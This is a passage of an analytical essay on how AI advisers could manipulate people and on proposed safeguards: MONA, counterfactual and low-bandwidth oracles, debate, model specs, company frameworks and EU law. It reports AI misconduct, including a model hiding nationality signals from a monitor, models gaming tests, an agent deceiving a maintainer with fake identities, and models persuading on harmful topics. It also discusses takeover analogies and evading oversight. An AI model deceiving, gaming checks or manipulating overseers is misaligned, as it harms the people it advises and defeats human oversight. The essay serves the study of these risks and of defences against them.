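If an AI system needs people's help, they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may not carry out orders. In the AISI incident, one maintainer's refusal was enough to keep harmful code out of a project.

The more particular people a plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If it needs 20 people, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is 12%. If automation cuts the number to five, the chance rises to 59%. Human refusal can therefore become a much weaker safeguard while machines are still far from able to do everything. It is also weaker if the system can replace anyone who refuses, as it often can when it chooses whom to approach.

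People also have to recognise what they should refuse. Refusal is most effective as a safeguard when a stranger makes an odd request, and less effective when the request comes from a trusted adviser or the job is divided into harmless-looking pieces. It offers almost no protection when people follow advice by default, because they don't want to refuse.

How long the need for human cooperation will restrain an AI system depends on what the system needs people to do. There is no reliable forecast of when robots will be able to dig up a street or maintain a power station without human help, and until then somebody has to agree to do that work. By contrast, software could already approve a utility's work orders, and a person signs them only because the rules require it. That restraint will last as long as people keep the rules even though they could save money by dropping them.

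People can also lose the ability to refuse an AI system's requests without any robots being involved. To shut off a utility main today, someone has to send a crew, and the crew can ask why. Once an engineer has fitted a remote valve and someone has connected it to the software, a signal is enough to shut off the main, so that engineer may be the last person in a position to refuse.

An AI system that no longer needs people loses a reason to manipulate them but also, as Bales notes, a reason to avoid harming them. Being needed can protect people even without goodwill, as when an employer has to feed and pay workers it cannot replace.

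### Conquests, coups and cults

People who worry about AI takeovers often cite cases in which a few people gained power over many. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec Empire fell two years later. But he had tens of thousands of local allies with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. His success is good evidence that an outsider can gain power by offering people something they already want, but we can't infer much from it about how often such attempts succeed. Other expeditions failed, including that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four returned.

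The British East India Company is a closer comparison, because it began as a useful trading partner and came to rule much of India with armies made up mainly of Indian soldiers. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled. The company's forces, including Indian soldiers who stayed loyal, defeated the rebels, and the British government then took over the company's territory. The soldiers could have refused earlier, but by the time many of them did, it was too late to win. The company also had ships, money and troops from Britain, whereas an AI system with no body would have to get all its help from the people it was trying to control, at least at first.

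Coups depend on people obeying orders. The leaders of the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow included the heads of the army and the secret police, but key units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Roughly half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed, which is an encouraging sign that people are willing to refuse, but the other half succeeded with only human persuasion.

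The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited chemists and doctors, whose education didn't protect them from a persuasive leader. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people. The cult stood out because it cut recruits off from their families, and the police arrested its leaders within months. An AI adviser that people use at work wouldn't need to isolate them, so its influence might be harder to notice.

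### Will institutions push back?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations adopt technology much more slowly than researchers invent it. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

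Slow adoption of AI would give people time to notice and correct problems, but some institutions, including the Pentagon, are adopting it quickly. The essay's account of who keeps control also explicitly excludes superintelligent AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea incoherent as usually understood. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, also notes this limit. Anyone who finds the idea coherent will therefore get little reassurance about superintelligent AI from their argument. A job controlling AI can also involve very little control. For example, the head of operations signs every order but has time to investigate only a tenth of them.

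Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes a sociologist's point of view and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that makes things better. In their account, people lose their influence without organising, striking or rioting, although people have usually resisted disruptive machines. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

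The criticism is fair, but the examples also support Kulveit and colleagues. The machine-breakers failed to get rid of the machines. The writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed them, and a strike puts no pressure on employers who don't need the strikers. People also organise against losses they can feel, such as losing a job, but the users in Sharma and colleagues' study liked the conversations that put their judgement at risk.

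Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent, but the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in very different ways. Competition may make them more alike, since a country that keeps people in charge could fall behind one that doesn't. But if even a few countries kept engineers who could run a water supply without AI, others could learn from them how to take back control.

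## What can be done to keep AI influence legitimate?

Some researchers have tried to build systems that gain nothing by changing people's minds and so have no incentive to manipulate them. Other measures limit what a system can say, give it rules of conduct, or have someone check its requests before anyone acts on them. The measures with the strongest theoretical guarantees also make a system much less useful as an adviser.

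### Giving no credit for persuasion

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* builds on the arrow diagrams that researchers use to find incentives. It calls parts of the world delicate if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a suitable reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example, since nobody can write down which beliefs a system should reward. The paper's method makes this unnecessary by scoring each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part.

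Suppose a remote valve on the water main would save 100 units of water. The engineer has a 30% chance of fitting it after reading a plain repair log, and an 80% chance after reading an alarming message. An ordinary objective scores the log at 30 and the alarming message at 80. A path-specific objective scores both messages using an estimate of what the engineer would believe after reading the log, which serves as the default. Both score 30, so the system gains nothing by alarming the engineer. It can still raise its score through better engineering, since finding a site where the valve would save 120 units would bring the score to 36.

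However, the system also gets no credit for giving good reasons. If it could find a photograph of severe corrosion that would raise the engineer's chance of fitting the valve to 90%, it would still score 30 for sending it. If finding the photograph took any effort, the system would do better not to look. The designers could include such photographs in the default, but they would then have to decide in advance what an honest adviser would send.

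In the paper's example, an AI agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long one 1, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent has no incentive to push, because its objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, however, the agent takes the short path and has no incentive to rescue them.

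In another test, on simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics a recommendation system showed them, the method slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the recommendations were random, so removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects. The method also needs an estimate of what people would have believed otherwise, which experiments alone can't provide over several steps. A utility could perhaps simulate its pumps well enough for this, but its engineers would be much harder to simulate.

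### Approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method that doesn't require a model of anyone's beliefs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards over a whole task, so a system can learn to take early steps that lead to reward only later. MONA scores each step only on its immediate reward and on how useful an overseer expects it to be, so later results don't change the score.

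Suppose the utility's system proposes a definition of leak risk in March and argues for the valve in June. The overseer rates a fair definition at 8 and a slanted one at 7. The June argument then scores 5 under the fair definition and 9 under the slanted one. Ordinary training favours the slanted definition because its total is 16, against 13 for the fair one. MONA counts only the overseer's rating of the definition itself, so it favours the fair one even though the overseer has never noticed the trick.

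Farquhar and colleagues tried this on language models. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that bad code could pass them. The model trained with MONA got lower scores in training but wrote programs that did better on tests it had not seen.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions based on its own summaries. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The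 MONA model didn't learn to signal nationality this way. This experiment is the more relevant one for advice, because a system could slant a report to an engineer in the same way without stating anything false.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't cure sycophancy, and their analysis shows that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its proposals. If the slanted definition had come with an explanation appealing enough to earn a 9 in March, training with MONA would have reinforced it too.

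The protection also disappears if the overseer's approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden code returned. A utility would be strongly tempted to make this mistake, because approving the kinds of proposal that have reduced leaks in the past looks like good management.

A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize as good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead. The case for waiting looks weaker now that an AI agent has invented several identities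 to wear down a real maintainer.

### Advisers that can say very little

A more drastic approach is to restrict the AI adviser to answering questions. Such a system is called an oracle. It could still manipulate people through its answers, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs meant to prevent this even if the oracle is superintelligent and has the goal of escaping.

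The counterfactual oracle earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the utility asks how much water a main will lose next year. With a probability of 1%, the answer goes into a locked file, and a year later an automatic system compares it with the meters and scores it. The other 99% of the time, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then does the engineer see the answer. In symbols, the reward is

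I × S

where S measures accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer stays unread and 0 if someone reads it. A manipulative answer needs a reader to work, but whenever there is a reader the score is already fixed at zero. The oracle doesn't know in advance which case it is in, so its best policy is to give the most accurate forecast every time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with arrows: no path runs from the actual reader to the reward.

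The oracle's answers describe what would happen if nobody read them, which is useful for warnings. If the oracle forecasts a burst pipe and the engineer repairs the pipe in time, the forecast was still right about what would have happened otherwise. But the answers are misleading when reading them changes the outcome they forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in a market where published forecasts affected profits. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after investors read a forecast of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but stayed well above zero for published ones.

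The design also limits the questions people can ask. To score an answer to "Would a remote valve reduce losses here?", the utility would sometimes have to fit the valve without having read the answer. The oracle also learns only from unread answers, so if 1% of answers go unread, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people can read all the real answers.

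Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of safe answers. The utility might ask which of 32 mains a crew should inspect first. The reply carries five bits of information, far too little for a persuasive story. But two such replies have 1,024 possible combinations, and several together might contain a dangerous message. The utility therefore has to score each answer before asking the next question, and the oracle's objective must cover only the current question.

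Even a short answer can cause what it predicts, as when a tip that a share will rise leads people to buy it and so raises its price. For choices that are hard to score, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing the oracle's pick with a random one. The utility could inspect the main the oracle chose and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle based on how much worse its pick was. Any organisation with an AI adviser could use this method, though it would need one extra inspection each time.

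Both designs assume that the oracle's only goal is to maximize its score. Training may not produce a system like that, and a system with some other goal could pursue it through the 99% of answers that people read. The safest versions are also poor advisers, because an answer like "Main 17" gives the engineer no reasons to weigh. Companies, meanwhile, are mostly building AI agents that explain themselves at length and then act. Oracles make more sense as a source of a few important forecasts, such as whether a pipe will fail, than as a replacement for the system the engineer talks to every day.

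### Rules of conduct and whether models follow them

Developers of commercial chatbots rely more on telling models how to behave and training them to comply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets such rules for its models. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits OpenAI to optimising for users' benefit and not for revenue. But most of the rules are defaults that businesses and users can override. There are good reasons for this, since a student preparing for a debate needs a one-sided argument, but a valve company can also ask for one.

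Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is more explicit about means. It tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate methods, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude is unwilling to disclose how it is influencing someone, which is close to the test of whether influence would survive disclosure. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it talks about but can't turn it against its users' basic interests, and Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These rules cover what Claude itself asserts, so writing a persuasive essay on request doesn't count as lying. Whether Claude should write the essay depends on the harm it could do.

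A written rule is useful even when a model breaks it, because outsiders can use it to criticise the company. But training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 deceived an open-source maintainer during AISI's tests six months after the company published its constitution.

#### Asking models to promote terrible things

The research organisation FAR.AI tests how models respond when told to persuade a user, on topics from whether cake is better than pie to terrorist recruitment. In August 2025 even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases, although leading models nearly always refused direct requests for help with a crime.

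Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test on newer models in February. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of the clearly harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, including on mass murder and child sexual abuse, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 35% of cases. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate only to 75%. Giving it more time to reason lowered the rate from about 90% to about 25%, while the other two models stayed near zero regardless of reasoning time.

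The results for GPT and Claude show that developers can train this behaviour out, but it can come back with the next release. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate swung widely from one version of Gemini Pro to another, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. All three companies have released new models since the study.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, up from roughly zero. Refusing every such request would be a mistake, because people have legitimate reasons to hear the argument for giving machines more autonomy. The test doesn't measure whether anyone was convinced, or whether a model would try to persuade people without being told to, so a model with a perfect score could still slant its practical advice.

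Google tests for some of this itself, in experiments that randomly assign people to material without AI, to a model with a goal of steering them, or to a model explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, and then measure what those people believe and do (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it did so more successfully. On average the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, but the sample was too small to rule out chance, so the result gives little reassurance and is a reason to run a larger test.

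Even a rule that a model follows perfectly may not be enough to keep the model's influence legitimate. Costello and colleagues found that a model that argues accurately can still persuade people with selected facts.

### Setting two systems against each other

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who has won. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A system that left out the replaced pipe would lose to one that mentioned it, so the engineer wouldn't have to know what to ask and would only have to check the point in dispute.

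Some experiments support this. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed factual claims, such as ones about Covid-19, after hearing from either a single AI adviser or two opposing ones. Debate improved their accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points. It helped people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics, who started with more mistaken beliefs.

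Khan's debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so judges always had some verified facts. The utility could check quotations from a repair log in the same way. This would help little with a forecast based on millions of pressure readings, where a dishonest debater can make an argument so long that its opponent can detect that there is a flaw but can't show the judge where it is. Theorists have proposed rules to avoid this problem, but their proofs depend on assumptions about how stable the debaters' estimates are.

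Debate also has to keep working as AI systems improve. Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated that debate would succeed about 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger than its overseer on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The other three oversight games they studied all succeeded less than 14% of the time. Even so, a safeguard that fails about half the time is too unreliable for critical systems such as a water supply.

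In a debate, a rival company's model makes a better opponent than a second copy of the same model, because two copies might both gain if the engineer trusted AI systems more. Debate also takes twice the computing power and much of the engineer's time, so it suits a few expensive decisions rather than forty maintenance tickets a week.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Leading developers publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act on their own. The company removed persuasion in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that OpenAI would instead deal with it through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning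 and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Critics objected at once. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of areas for further research. But a safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change to Fortune, saying that manipulation is hard to test before release.

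The defence is partly right. A laboratory test can show that a model moves opinions by ten points, but not what a political party or a fraudster will do with that model. But the difficulty of testing is a poor reason to stop, and experiments since then have measured signatures, donations and medical decisions. Investigating misuse also catches only part of the problem, because it can find an account that runs a network of fake voters but not a model that gives slanted advice to a satisfied customer.

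OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026 for legal reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European requirements, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. For each of the other three, the framework defines three tiers of capability, with examples of what a model in each tier could do. It defines no tiers for manipulation and states only that the approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was also preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework.

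Google, by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google would then have to strengthen its safeguards, which might include further training, monitoring and checks on users' identity. It would also have to write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get internal approval before releasing the model to the public.

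The threshold is still marked as exploratory and has no numerical value. Google can also consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. Each company could make the same argument about the others. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the whole framework for relying on Google's own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

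Google also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate other people. A system that manipulated the engineer for its own ends would fall under a different part of the framework, which covers models that could evade oversight. Under that part, models are assessed for stealth and awareness of their own situation but not for persuasiveness, though persuading an overseer is one of the simplest ways to evade oversight.

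### European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. This ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

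The ban can apply whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's aim or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether software can have intentions. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. Suppose the advisory system invents a third burst and the engineer fits the valve because of it. The system has changed the engineer's decision by deception. But if the valve protects the city as intended, nobody has suffered significant harm, and the ban probably doesn't apply. The system may have gained a way to control the water main, but the Act does not list that as a harm.

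The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with the most capable models before any harm occurs. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which is why OpenAI's paperwork covers manipulation again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act makes the underlying duties binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect them. The code covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it fits the case of the politician whose AI turns them against an adviser much better than that of a single engineer.

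The code's weakness is that companies still design most of the tests. A regulator can ask why OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, but can't easily say what those tiers should be, since researchers haven't agreed on a measure. Laws may do more good by requiring simple things that anyone can check. Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. In Europe, this rule would have determined what Luna had to tell its applicants before a telephone interview.

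### Safeguards at work

An employer can act without waiting for better training methods or regulators. The utility, for example, can decide what a request from its software must contain and who must agree to it.

Telling people that a request comes from software is easy, and the main drawback is that some of them will say no, as Luna predicted. Those people care whether they are dealing with software, which is a reason to tell them. Disclosure protects people's choice about whom to deal with, but it shouldn't be expected to make them much less open to persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed policy messages to about 1,600 Americans and found that labelling the messages as written by AI didn't make them noticeably less persuasive.

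Telling people the purpose of a task is more useful, because it gives them something specific to object to. For example, a contractor who runs a cable to a valve chamber should know that the cable will let software close the valve. The purpose is sometimes confidential, especially in work on a city's water supply, and a dishonest system can state a false one. Both problems are smaller if the person who authorised the work explains its purpose, since that person can also tell the contractor when part of it is confidential.

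Spending limits work without anyone having to judge an AI system's arguments. They need to cover the total for a project, since a system with a limit of $500 per payment can buy a $4,000 motor in eight instalments. They don't restrict unpaid help, such as the campaign for GPT-4o or a volunteer's approval of code. Platforms that carry requests from AI systems can also screen them, though RentAHuman seems not to have done so.

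Independent checks are expensive, so the utility should save them for decisions that are hard to reverse or that give the advisory software new powers. Fitting a valve that only the control room can operate doesn't need one, but connecting that valve to the network does, because the software could then operate it. Someone who hasn't discussed the connection with the software should approve it, using the repair log and the network plan instead of the software's summary of them. This check doesn't depend on catching the software in a lie, because even if it manipulated the engineer into fitting the valve, it can't close the valve without the connection.

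Finally, every request should name a person who is responsible for it and whom the worker can call. Workers can then take their doubts to someone other than the software, and victims have someone to hold responsible, whatever lawmakers decide about liability. This fails if the named person has no time to check the requests. Someone who approves 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, one person can handle only 24 a day, so the utility has to hire more people or have its software make fewer requests.
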